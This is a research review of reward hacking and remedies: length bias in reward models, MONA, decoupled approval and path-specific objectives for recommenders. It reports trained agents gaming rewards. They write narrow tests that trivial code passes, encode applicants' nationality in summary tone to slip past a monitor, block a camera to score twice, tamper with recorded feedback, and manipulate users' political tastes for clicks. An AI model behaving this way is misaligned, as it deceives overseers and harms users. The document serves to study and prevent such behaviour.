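| Gemma 2 9B, standard | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, bias removed | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

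The preferred answer is longer in 58% of the test pairs, so overall accuracy favours a reward model that relies on length. If these pairs and the remaining pairs counted equally as groups, accuracy would rise from 68.8% to 69.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 64.2% to 67.7% for Gemma 2 9B.

Policies trained with the new reward models wrote answers about 30% shorter. With GPT-4 as the judge, the length-controlled win rate against the starting model rose from 58.6% to 62.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.4% to 59.5% for Gemma 2 9B. The uncorrected win rates rose too, even though they tend to favour long answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, both scores rose by about 1.6 points, to 19.0% and 19.6%. In the same experiments, the two-headed reward model raised the length-controlled win rate by less than one point.

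Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people's real preferences may depend on length. Thorough explanations are often better than brief ones, and some users ask for detail. A reward model whose scores are unrelated to length would then undervalue the answers these users want.

### Requiring the same scores at every length

Scores can have zero correlation with length and still depend on it, for example if medium-length answers score higher than both short and long ones. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes sorting answers into groups by length and penalising the reward model for any difference between the groups in the whole distribution of its scores. The difference is measured by the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which is the largest difference between two groups in the average of any function of the scores, within a certain class of functions.

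The penalty is based on a causal argument. An ideal reward model would give an answer the same score if its length changed but nothing else that matters did. Researchers seldom have pairs of answers that differ only in this way, but under the paper's causal model, any reward model with this property would also give scores that are statistically independent of length. The penalty enforces this independence. It cannot guarantee the property itself, since scores may be independent of length for other reasons.

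In tests with Llama 3 8B, policies trained this way had higher win scores against the starting model, at comparable lengths, than policies trained on a standard reward model with a length penalty. The paper also tests a second version, which applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. Both versions did well on length, but their results differed when the researchers used them to remove another feature. They trained a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a certain topic, such as music. On reviews that mentioned the topic, average accuracy rose from 74% to 88% with the first version and fell to 58% with the second. Both versions made the model less dependent on the topic, so the drop in accuracy depended on how the feature was removed, and measuring only the remaining bias would have missed it.

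### Writing the missing comparisons

Unlike Wang, Zhao and their co-authors, Kim and colleagues create matched answers. They take pairs in which the preferred answer is longer and have a language model rewrite the answers, changing either the length or the meaning while keeping the other the same. If a reward model prefers answer A to answer B, but usually reverses its choice when only the length of one of them changes, they attribute the original preference to length. This happened in 47% of about 50,000 pairs. They then train the reward model to prefer B to a version of A with the same length as B, and to prefer each original answer to a version with worse content.

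The policy trained on this reward had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for the policy trained on the biased reward. Its uncorrected win rate was also higher, at 32.6% compared with 28.5%, and its answers were about 45% shorter. Both policies were evaluated against Llama 2 7B, an older model.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The label for each new pair comes from the reward model's own judgement at equal length, which may be wrong. The corrected reward model also chose the better answer in only 50.6% of pairs on RewardBench, about the same as guessing, so it is hard to explain how it could nearly double a policy's win rate by recognising better content. A test with definite answers would help to show whether it did.

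### Penalties on reasoning length

An outcome reward for a reasoning model checks only the final answer, so it does not directly reward length. Developers may still add a length penalty, because generating each token takes time and money. Accuracy then falls if the policy cuts tokens that it needed to find the answer.

An example with invented numbers shows how this depends on the size of the penalty. Half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the policy can reason for either 1,000 or 4,000 tokens. On easy problems, it is right 95% of the time with short reasoning and 96% with long. On hard problems, the figures are 20% and 50%. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus c for every thousand tokens. Long reasoning therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 3c.

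| Penalty c | Easy problems | Hard problems | Average tokens | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | long | long | 4,000 | 73.0 |
| 0.02 | short | long | 2,500 | 72.5 |
| 0.12 | short | short | 1,000 | 57.5 |

The small penalty reduces token use by 38% and accuracy by half a percentage point, while the large one reduces token use by 75% and accuracy by 15.5 points. Developers who tested only on easy problems would see accuracy fall by one point in both cases and might choose the large penalty.

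Even the small penalty can do harm if it starts too early. Suppose that early in training the policy solves 2% of hard problems with short reasoning and 5% with long reasoning. The gain of 3 points is smaller than the added length penalty of 6, so training pushes the policy towards short reasoning, and it may never practise the long reasoning that would eventually solve half of these problems. As with the sparse rewards in the previous section, the best policy for the objective still reasons at length on hard problems, but training may not find it.

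Developers can avoid this by applying the penalty only to correct answers. At the start of training, the expected reward on a hard problem is then 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.020, for short reasoning and 0.05 × 0.92, or 0.046, for long reasoning, so training favors long reasoning. On easy problems, short reasoning still has the higher expected reward, 0.93 against 0.88, so developers keep the 38% saving.

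## Withholding later outcomes from the training signal

Developers can also keep every reward but stop later rewards from training earlier actions, and train those actions on overseer approval instead. Suppose the tutor writes a quiz, then teaches a lesson, and the pupil takes the quiz. A judge rewards the quiz for having no errors, and the pupil's score is the reward for the lesson.

| | Approval of the quiz | Pupil's score | Total |
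|---|---|---|---|
| Broad quiz | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Narrow quiz | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Ordinary training favours narrow quizzes because they earn a higher total reward. If the designers train the quiz-writing step on the judge's approval alone, a narrow quiz and a broad one both earn 1.0, so the tutor gains nothing by narrowing the quiz. The pupil's score still trains the teaching step. The judge doesn't have to detect overly narrow quizzes, as long as they don't earn more approval than broad ones.

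*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a general method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimisation is myopic because it ignores what happens after the current step, while the overseer who gives the approval tries to look ahead.

### The two objectives

For the first action in an episode of T steps, ordinary training increases the expected value of

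r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T,

where r₁ is the immediate reward, the other terms are later rewards and γ is the discount factor. MONA increases the expected value of

r₁ + A₁,

where A₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the episode. The later rewards no longer affect the training of the first action, but each still trains the action that directly earns it. MONA withholds all later outcomes in this way, whereas a path-specific objective withholds only those that pass through a named variable.

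Farquhar and colleagues describe the difference using *control incentives*. A policy has a control incentive on a variable if its action can affect the variable and the variable can affect the quantity that training increases. Ordinary training gives the policy control incentives on every later situation and reward, while MONA limits them to the action's immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval.

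MONA therefore targets *multi-step reward hacks*, which need at least two steps to work. It doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering a user who rates each answer or misleading the overseer about the current action. Multi-step hacks can also still occur, because a policy may take the first step if it looks good for other reasons or if the policy already had a tendency to take it before this training.

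### Programming tests and loan decisions

Two of the paper's environments use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In the programming environment, the model writes ten tests for a problem and then writes code to solve it. A fixed copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The reward for the code is the share of these tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length.

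Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times with the same rewards. Ordinary training reached a higher training reward, but the resulting code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model had learned to write correct but very narrow tests that trivial code could pass. MONA reached a lower training reward but did better on the separate tests. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no final figures. The starting point was also artificial, because the model could already solve such problems well and the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

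In the loan environment, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the rewarded decision matches the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and nationality in all of them. The model earns 1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so the best expected reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

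Models trained with MONA earned a reward of about 0.4, and ordinarily trained models earned more. Penalties from the monitor were negligible for both. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinarily trained models' reward fell sharply because they had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, while the MONA models' reward did not change. MONA's lower training reward therefore does not mean its models were worse at the intended task, since the other models' extra reward came from information the designers did not want them to use.

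The monitor seems to have contributed little to this result. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded references to nationality. The ordinarily trained model still conveyed nationality indirectly without mentioning it openly. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. MONA probably worked here mainly because it kept the reward for the decision from training the summary.

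In another environment, withholding later outcomes made no visible difference. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this at times, but under both methods they settled on bidding up to their limits. So the paper's main results come from environments where agents do learn a hack under ordinary training.

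### Camera Dropbox

In the third main environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid is meant to push only one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera. The training reward gives 1 point for each box and subtracts 0.01 for each step. The true reward subtracts a point for the second box.

Suppose the agent can do the intended task in 5 steps and the hack in 15.

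| | Training reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Intended task | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Hack | 1.85 | −0.15 |

Ordinary training favours the hack. Under MONA, the approval for a move is the true reward that an ideal agent could still earn after it. A move towards the hole leaves 4 steps, so its approval is 0.96. A first move towards obstructing the camera might leave 6 steps to the intended finish, so its approval would be 0.94. After the 0.01 penalty for the move itself, the two options are worth 0.95 and 0.93, so the agent heads for the hole. Neither value includes the point for the second box.

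Farquhar and colleagues calculated this approval from the true reward, so it is perfect. When they added a lot of random noise to it, the agent needed to plan more than one step ahead to do the task well. But if the agent planned too far ahead, the hack returned. The agent could safely plan further when the hack took more steps to set up, although designers would not normally know how many steps an undiscovered hack takes.

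When MONA training started from a policy that always used the hack, the policy unlearned it. MONA can therefore remove the hack as well as keep the agent from discovering it.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports how often agents did each of these things, and also tests approval learned from data.

| Share of episodes, % | Hack | Intended task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
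| Ordinary training | 91.5 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0 | 11.9 | 88.1 |

The figures for ordinary training and perfect approval come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released with their code. Heath used these data to confirm the contrast but did not repeat the full training runs.

For the learned approval, Heath trained one simple classifier to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict the hack, and used the difference between their probabilities as the reward. The best agent trained for 1,536 steps, or about 31 episodes of the maximum length, compared with about a million steps in the original experiment. Its average true reward was −0.363. An agent that uses all 50 steps without scoring gets −0.5, so this average is consistent with an agent that usually ran out of time.

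The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that seldom gets one box into the hole has little chance of getting two in. Heath acknowledges this and notes that most settings had only one training run. Longer runs could improve performance or produce the hack.

### Good plans that the overseer cannot foresee

MONA need not reduce performance on the true goal. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected reward the best policy would go on to earn, MONA's best policy is also the best policy for the ordinary objective. If the approval instead equals the expected reward a human expert would go on to earn, MONA's best policy does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it chooses the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. That action can be better than the one the expert would have chosen.

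Real overseers make mistakes, which change which policy training favours. Suppose a pupil retains 60% of the lesson if the tutor shows a worked solution immediately, and 80% if the tutor first lets the pupil struggle with the problem. The judge expects 60% from the worked solution but only 50% from the struggle. Ordinary training on measured retention would eventually favour the struggle. MONA favours the worked solution, and more training won't change that, because the measured retention is never credited to the step where the tutor makes this choice. Potential-based reward shaping avoids this problem because it keeps the final reward in the objective.

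Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised it as brilliant only after the game. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. AlphaGo's designers would have had little reason to give up such moves, because winning was exactly what they wanted and the rules of Go define it fully.

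Withholding later outcomes is easier to justify when the final reward is a poor measure of the goal and the overseer can judge individual steps well. In the programming environment, the final reward depended on tests the model wrote itself, and withholding it from the test-writing step improved the code. But the paper doesn't measure how much performance would be lost by using MONA on a realistic task with an accurate final reward. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for 2025 systems and recommended better monitoring first. They proposed MONA for future systems whose hacks people may be unable to detect.

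The designers also have to decide how much counts as one step. If the tutor plans a whole course in a single step, the plan may contain a hack. Shorter steps leave less room for one but rely more on the overseer to connect them into a good course.

### From foresight to achieved outcomes

Designers might try to correct the overseer's mistakes by basing approval on actual outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of designs and expect them to be less safe the more approval depends on outcomes.

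| Basis of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| How well the action fits the overseer's own plan for finishing the task | Good plans that the overseer could not carry out earn nothing |
| The overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be to the agent | Good plans that the overseer does not understand earn nothing |
| A prediction from a better-informed source, such as a prediction market | The source may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
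| The result when the overseer or a fixed policy finishes the task | The agent can steer whoever finishes the task into completing a hack |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulator | The incentives are nearly those of ordinary training, apart from anything the simulator leaves out |
| The result the agent achieves in the real environment | The method is ordinary training |

The last row follows from the two objectives. If the overseer sets A₁ to the later rewards the agent actually earned, γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T, then r₁ + A₁ equals the ordinary objective.

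Farquhar and colleagues tested one of the intermediate designs in the loan environment. They had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The applicant's nationality again affected the decisions. The frozen copy could not learn a code for nationality, but the summarising model learned which tone would change the copy's decisions. This approval rewards the summarising step for conveying nationality, just as the original reward did, even though it looks like an independent judgement of the summary.

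### Approval of an action that the agent does not take

Even if an overseer judges only the current action, that action can corrupt the training signal by altering the recorded approval. To address this, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* proposes drawing two actions independently from the policy at each step. The agent carries out one, and the overseer gives feedback on the other, called the *query*. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to this feedback.

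Suppose the intended action deserves an approval of 1 and a tampering action deserves 0, but carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to whatever approval the system records. If the supervisor always judges the action taken, the recorded values are 1 and 10, and training favours tampering. Now suppose the supervisor judges an independent query and the agent tampers with probability p. The average recorded values are

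intended action: 1 + 10p, tampering action: 0 + 10p.

The intended action is always ahead by 1 if tampering adds the same amount whatever the query is. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. The guarantee fails if an action can raise the recorded approval specifically for itself.

The experiments tested the method in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples and moving certain blocks changes the recorded feedback. Two versions of the method used *policy gradients*, which adjust action probabilities directly, and two used Q-learning.

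| | Episodes with tampering, % | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary training with a penalty for detected tampering | 84 | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18 | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6 | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26 | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12 | 11.9 |
| Training on a reward that cannot be altered | 6 | 14.8 |

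The penalty failed because the agent learned to tamper in ways the detector missed. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came with the switch to approval of the current action, before any decoupling. But this switch also gave the agent better information, because the researchers took the approval from a network they had trained on the true reward without tampering. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much worse the agent would perform with a less knowledgeable supervisor.

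Decoupling did not consistently reduce final performance. With policy gradients, the gain of 0.3 is within the variation between training runs, which was below 1 point. In a second task, decoupling lowered the true reward from 14.4 to 13.7 with policy gradients and raised it from 10.0 to 13.4 with Q-learning. The benefit was clearer in 1,000 small random environments where corruptions could be large. Decoupled policy gradients reached at least 80% of the approver's true reward every time, while training on approval of the action taken did so 35% of the time.

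The researchers compared only fully trained agents, so their results don't measure learning speed. The two-action example suggests that decoupling could slow learning. If the agent tampers half the time, the added 0 or 10 points create noise with a standard deviation of 5, while the difference the agent must learn is only 1 point. Estimating that difference with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 200 queries about each action. Without tampering, one query about each would be enough. The noise shrinks as the agent learns to stop tampering.

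Human supervisors may also find decoupled feedback harder to give, because they see the results of the action the agent takes but have to imagine the results of the action they are asked about.

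## Removing the route through users' opinions in a recommender

A recommender that earns a reward for every click can raise its reward by finding posts that suit a user's tastes, or by changing those tastes so that later posts get more clicks. Many designers would object to the second method. MONA would remove the incentive to change tastes, but the recommender would then get no credit for good service that brings users back. A path-specific objective can keep that credit and remove only the reward that comes through the user's opinions.

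Koen Holtman gives a small example in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. A recommender chooses five posts in advance and shows them one at a time. After each suggestion, the user either clicks or leaves the site. If the posts are about cats, the user clicks each one with probability 50%. If they are about pandas, the user clicks the first with probability only 40%, but reading it changes the user's opinion of pandas, and they then click all the others. The expected numbers of clicks are

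cats: 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ = 0.97,

pandas: 0.4 × 5 = 2.0.

A recommender trained on clicks therefore learns to show pandas, although users initially like them less.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses such cases with *causal influence diagrams*. These diagrams have a node for the agent's decision, one or more nodes for the quantity it is trained to increase, and nodes for other relevant variables. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into the decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. In the recommender's diagram, the choice of posts affects clicks both directly and through the user's later opinions.

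Everitt and colleagues call the kind of control incentive that MONA limits an *instrumental control incentive*. To test for one, we keep the best action but give a variable the value it would have had after some other action. The incentive exists if this changes the expected reward for every best policy.

| Expected clicks | Opinions change as they really would | Opinions stay as they were |
|---|---|---|
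| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

Showing pandas is the best action and gets 2.0 clicks. If the user saw the same panda posts but kept the opinions that cat posts would have produced, the recommender would get 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4⁵, or about 0.66 clicks. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on opinions.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone is often enough to rule out this incentive. If no chain of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the reward, the incentive can't exist, whatever the numbers are. If there is such a chain, the incentive exists for at least some numbers. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is, and the test's reliability depends on how well the designers know what causes what.

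Although the designers can't stop posts from affecting users' opinions, they can keep the changed opinions from affecting the reward. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. In Holtman's example, this model predicts 0.97 clicks for cats and 0.66 for pandas, so the recommender shows cats.

### Whether the lost clicks are a loss

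Removing the route through users' opinions reduces the recommender's clicks by 52%. That is a loss for a company whose goal is clicks, but it is less clear whether users lose anything.

With cats, half the users find at least one post they want to click, compared with 40% for pandas, so cats are the better choice judged by the tastes users arrived with. The extra clicks on pandas all come from people whose tastes the first panda post changed. Suppose a click that reflects an original taste is worth 1 to the user, and a click that reflects a changed taste is worth v. Cats are then worth 0.97 and pandas 0.4 + 1.6v, so pandas serve users better if v is above 0.36. The recommender would record the same clicks whether the user has discovered a lasting interest, in which case v might be close to 1, or acquired a habit they regret, in which case v might be zero or negative.

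Asking users afterwards would not fully settle the matter, because someone who came to love pandas through the recommender will judge the posts by that new taste.

The extra clicks are easier to give up in the simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023). A recommender chooses 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each simulated user has a probability of clicking on posts from each source. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on posts from their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this assumption on studies of social media.

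The recommender, trained by Q-learning, used most of the first quarter of the posts it showed left-wing users to learn what they liked. It then mainly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked, and later benefited from their increased interest in left-wing posts. It manipulated every type of user except centrists.

A rough calculation shows why this increases total clicks. The most left-wing user initially clicks 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, so showing eight right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones loses 2.4 expected clicks. If this raises the chance of a click on a left-wing post to 75%, the maximum in the simulation, each later left-wing post adds 0.35 expected clicks. Seven such posts add 2.45, slightly more than the loss. A recommender without this incentive would get fewer clicks, but few designers would count the difference as a loss in the true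 goal.

Kasirzadeh and Evans designed a simple environment so that manipulation could succeed. Their result shows that an ordinary learning method can find a manipulative strategy, but it doesn't show how often real users respond this way.

### How a path-specific objective is calculated

The model of original preferences is one way to remove the route through opinions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a more general method for agents that make many decisions in a row. It has four steps:

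1. The designers choose the variable to protect, Z. For a recommender, Z is the user's opinions. Other variables, such as the user's loyalty to the site, stay unprotected.
2. They choose a default action and estimate how Z would have evolved after it.
3. For each action the agent might take, they calculate the total reward if Z followed this default course while everything else responded to the action.
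4. They train the agent to choose the action with the highest result.

The objective for an action a is therefore

E[total reward | action a, Z as it would have been under the default].

The formal definition also subtracts the expected reward of the default action, but this is the same for every a and doesn't affect the choice. For later actions, the calculation assumes the agent will follow the policy it currently expects to follow.

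If a satisfied user returns more often, the later clicks still count, because they come through loyalty. So the designers can remove the long-term effect through users' opinions from the objective and keep the one through loyalty.

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. For example, there may be no acceptable ranking of political opinions, or the designers may not trust themselves to write one. A trading program may be able to affect the price of an asset, but rewarding it for doing so might amount to illegal market manipulation. The designers can't add a reward term for the right value of Z in such cases, so they remove the incentive to influence it.

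Much depends on the estimate in the second step.

| Basis of the estimate | Assumed opinions | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What they would be if a trusted policy chose the posts | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | What they would become under a rule for natural change | Knowledge of how opinions usually change |
| Fixed state | What they are at the start | Opinions that change little by themselves |

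The estimate of users' opinions must not depend on the action the agent is considering, or the incentive to influence those opinions returns. If the designers estimate opinions from the real effects of the agent's own policy, the result is the same as ordinary training.

Several earlier methods fit this scheme. The model of original preferences is a fixed-state baseline, and decoupled approval is a policy baseline in which the default action is another action sampled from the agent's policy.

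Kasirzadeh and Evans object that a fixed model of preferences serves users badly when something other than the recommender changes their interests. A user who becomes interested in politics might click on many political posts, but a recommender with an outdated model would keep showing few of them. In Holtman's example, suppose a visit to the zoo gives a user a passion for pandas. The user would now click all five panda posts, yet the recommender would still show cats and get 0.97 clicks. Here the removal harms the user and lowers the score. A policy or state baseline could allow for the zoo visit, but only if the designers can distinguish natural changes from those the recommender caused.

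The objective is also hard to measure, because after more than one step, experiments alone generally can't identify the effect that the method needs. Suppose a user sees panda posts, becomes more loyal and comes to like pandas. The designers need to know how this user would behave with the increased loyalty but the original opinion of pandas. An experiment can show panda posts to some users and cat posts to others, but the two groups may not include anyone with both that loyalty and that opinion. A simulator can calculate the result directly, but with real users the designers have to make further assumptions.

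### The ice cream and the person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts on the way. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself, and then take the short path.

The protected variable is the person's position, which the objective fixes at "on the path". Under that assumption, the short path stays blocked even after the agent barges into the person. To show the true goal, Farquhar and colleagues deduct 11 points for barging.

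| Plan | Stated reward | Reward with the person kept on the path | Stated reward minus the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Barge, then take the short path | 10 | 0 | −1 |

The ordinary agent barges and earns 10, while the path-specific agent takes the long path and earns 1. Removing the route therefore lowers the stated reward by 90%, but the path-specific agent does better by 2 points once the harm is counted.

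In an example this simple, the designers could just add the penalty to the reward. The method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty and therefore nobody can calculate the last column.

The path-specific agent still responds to the person's position. In another version, every action has a 10% chance of being random, so the agent sometimes barges into the person by accident. Once the person is in the river, the objective treats that position as fixed, and the agent takes the short path. It averages 1.43 on the stated reward and 0.9 when the harm is counted. Taking the long path at that point would lower the reward without reducing the harm.

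The same flexibility has a drawback in a recommender. Suppose the designers update the assumed opinions before each decision, and a user comes to like pandas because the recommender happened to show some. The recommender will then treat that taste as given and keep showing pandas. It has no incentive to create the taste, but it can benefit from the taste once it exists. If the designers instead keep the opinions from the user's first visit, the recommender can't benefit from such changes, but its model of the user becomes outdated, as Kasirzadeh and Evans warn.

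### Less drift in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues also tested path-specific objectives in a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, small neural networks choose articles for a sample of users, who click with a probability that depends on their preferences. A click makes users of that type more loyal, so they appear more often in later samples. Users also become more interested in the types of article they see.

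The networks learn from each step by gradient descent. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful ones. This selection favours networks that attract predictable users or make users' tastes more predictable, even if no single update rewards them for it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore applied the path-specific objective to the score used to choose which networks to copy. They protected users' preferences but not their loyalty, because they considered it acceptable to build loyalty through good service.

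They tried all three baselines: a policy that chose articles at random, a rule that made each user's favourite type slightly more popular at every step, and the users' initial preferences. Over 100 runs of each method, preferences drifted less with all three than with ordinary training. The random policy worked marginally better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

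The unchanged accuracy is encouraging, but manipulation may have brought little advantage in that environment to begin with. In Holtman's example, and probably in the political simulation, the extra clicks come from manipulation, so an effective removal must reduce clicks.

Preferences also drifted when the recommendations were random, because users in this simulation always become more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender shows users the same topics repeatedly, which speeds up the drift. A path-specific objective removes the incentive to change users' preferences, but recommending what they like can still change those preferences as a side effect.

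The same mechanism undermined an earlier remedy. Krueger and his co-authors had proposed moving each network to a different group of users at every step, so that it seldom benefits from changes it has caused. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, this reduced preference drift at first by slowing learning. Later it improved accuracy, and preferences drifted more.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only if the protected variable is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare stability to making people type out a command in full before it deletes their files, which prevents most accidental deletions but wouldn't stop a saboteur. The method suits variables that are protected against accidents in this way but not against deliberate manipulation. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically about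 what they read. But if the posts a person finds most interesting would also radicalise them, a recommender can do serious harm without any incentive to change their beliefs.

The simulation can't show whether less drift is better for users. Farquhar and colleagues gave a true score for the ice cream example but not for this simulation, because they did not know how a recommender should ideally affect people's preferences.

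### When another variable carries the influence

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes a redesign based on users' original opinions. Armstrong and Gorman argue that, under this redesign, the incentive can return through a variable that changes together with the protected one.

One example is a mobile game whose operator wants players to buy expensive items. The program that matches players can put a beginner against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The beginner loses, concludes that the weapon decided the match, and buys it. To prevent this, the designers base the program's reward on a prediction of what the player would buy if they still ranked the weapons as they did before the match.

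This works when one opponent carries a plain longsword and the other carries a flashy, more expensive sword that is no better. The player learns from either match that swords are useful, and only their ranking of the two swords differs. With the original ranking, the player would buy the cheaper sword, so the program has no incentive to choose the opponent with the flashy one.

The next example replaces the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace. A player who loses to a mace also learns how to use one, so losing changes the player's knowledge as well as the ranking. The table adds invented prices of 5 for the longsword and 20 for the mace.

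| Opponent's weapon | Player's knowledge | Player's ranking | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Swords | Original | 5 |
| Mace | Maces | Mace overrated | 20 |
| Mace | Maces | Original | Never observed |

The redesigned objective depends on the last row, for which the program has no data. Two explanations of the extra spending fit the data it does have perfectly. If the program attributes the spending to the ranking, it predicts 5 for that row, and the incentive disappears. If it attributes the spending to knowledge, it predicts 20 and keeps choosing the mace.

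The program can also fit the data by attributing part of the extra 15 to the ranking and the rest to knowledge. If the ranking's share is λ, the program predicts 5 + 15(1 − λ) for the missing row, which exceeds 5 unless λ is 1. A linear model trained to keep its weights small would split the extra 15 equally, as the reward model in the section on predictors split its weight between explanation and lesson time. It would predict 12.5 for the missing row and still choose the mace.

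Armstrong and Gorman doubt that it would help to get the missing data from a few unusual players. An artist, for example, might buy the mace because it looks good and pay no attention to a weapon's power, so the ranking would never change. The program would then choose everyone's opponents based on this artist's behavior.

In the comments, Tom Everitt agreed that an agent with no control incentive over a variable may still influence it as a side effect. He and his co-authors had therefore added the word "instrumental" to the term "control incentive". Armstrong replied that the danger went beyond side effects, because an agent could learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Everitt acknowledged that there might be subtleties here.

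Everitt replies by defending the theorem, which is about the reward an agent would earn in a known causal model, but the objection is about an agent that has to learn the model from data. Carey and colleagues had themselves warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if one variable can act as a proxy for another.

The designers may also disagree about what counts as manipulation. If players buy the mace because they have learned to use it, the prediction of 20 is correct, and the program is using a route that the designers left open. The designers could protect players' knowledge as well as the ranking. Holtman points out that each additional protected variable weakens the program's ability to increase purchases, and that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to do the same thing. Closing all the correlated routes may therefore reduce performance much more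 than closing only the one the designers first objected to.

### Learning what users would have clicked

The redesigned recommender needs a model of what users would click if earlier posts had not influenced them. Ordinary click records don't show this directly, because most clicks come from people who have already seen other recommendations. Carey and colleagues suggest assuming that posts don't affect each other, or training the model on data from users who each saw only one post.

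Holtman replies that the assumption is false in practice. Showing each user one post would work, but would severely limit the useful training data. He expects this could make recommendations much worse, whether measured by engagement or by users' satisfaction.

Suppose a site has a million users who each see 50 of its 1,000 posts. If the posts are spread evenly, each one has 50,000 showings, and the standard error of a click rate near 50% is about 0.2 percentage points. If the recommender uses only each user's first showing, each post has 1,000 showings, and the standard error rises to 1.6 points. That may be accurate enough for averages, but one response per user can't show which tastes go together, such as whether people who like cat posts also like posts about cooking. The recommender would lose much of the information it needs to suit posts to individuals, including information that has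 nothing to do with manipulation.

Unlike the missing panda clicks, this loss leaves users worse off by any reasonable standard, because the recommender can't find posts they would already enjoy. The loss comes from how the designers estimate the objective, so a better estimate could reduce it without restoring the incentive to manipulate.

*BPL* (2025) studies a related problem, in which a recommender's suggestions shape the behaviour it later learns from. According to the paper, many methods that try to correct the resulting bias in the data do well on tests designed to measure preferences without that bias, but often lose considerable accuracy on ordinary tests. *BPL* proposes a method intended to do well on both. Some of the lost accuracy may not reflect worse recommendations, because the ordinary tests contain the same bias that the methods try to correct. But people also use recommenders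 under these ordinary conditions, so some of the loss may make the service worse.

Users may also react to being influenced. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting too far. If real users do this, they may ignore posts that interest them, which makes their original preferences harder to learn from clicks.

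Neither of these papers trains a recommender on a path-specific objective. The small 2022 simulation is therefore still the most direct evidence here of how much removing the route through opinions worsens a recommender's performance. It had no real users and did not measure user welfare.

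## Removing engagement signals from social media feeds

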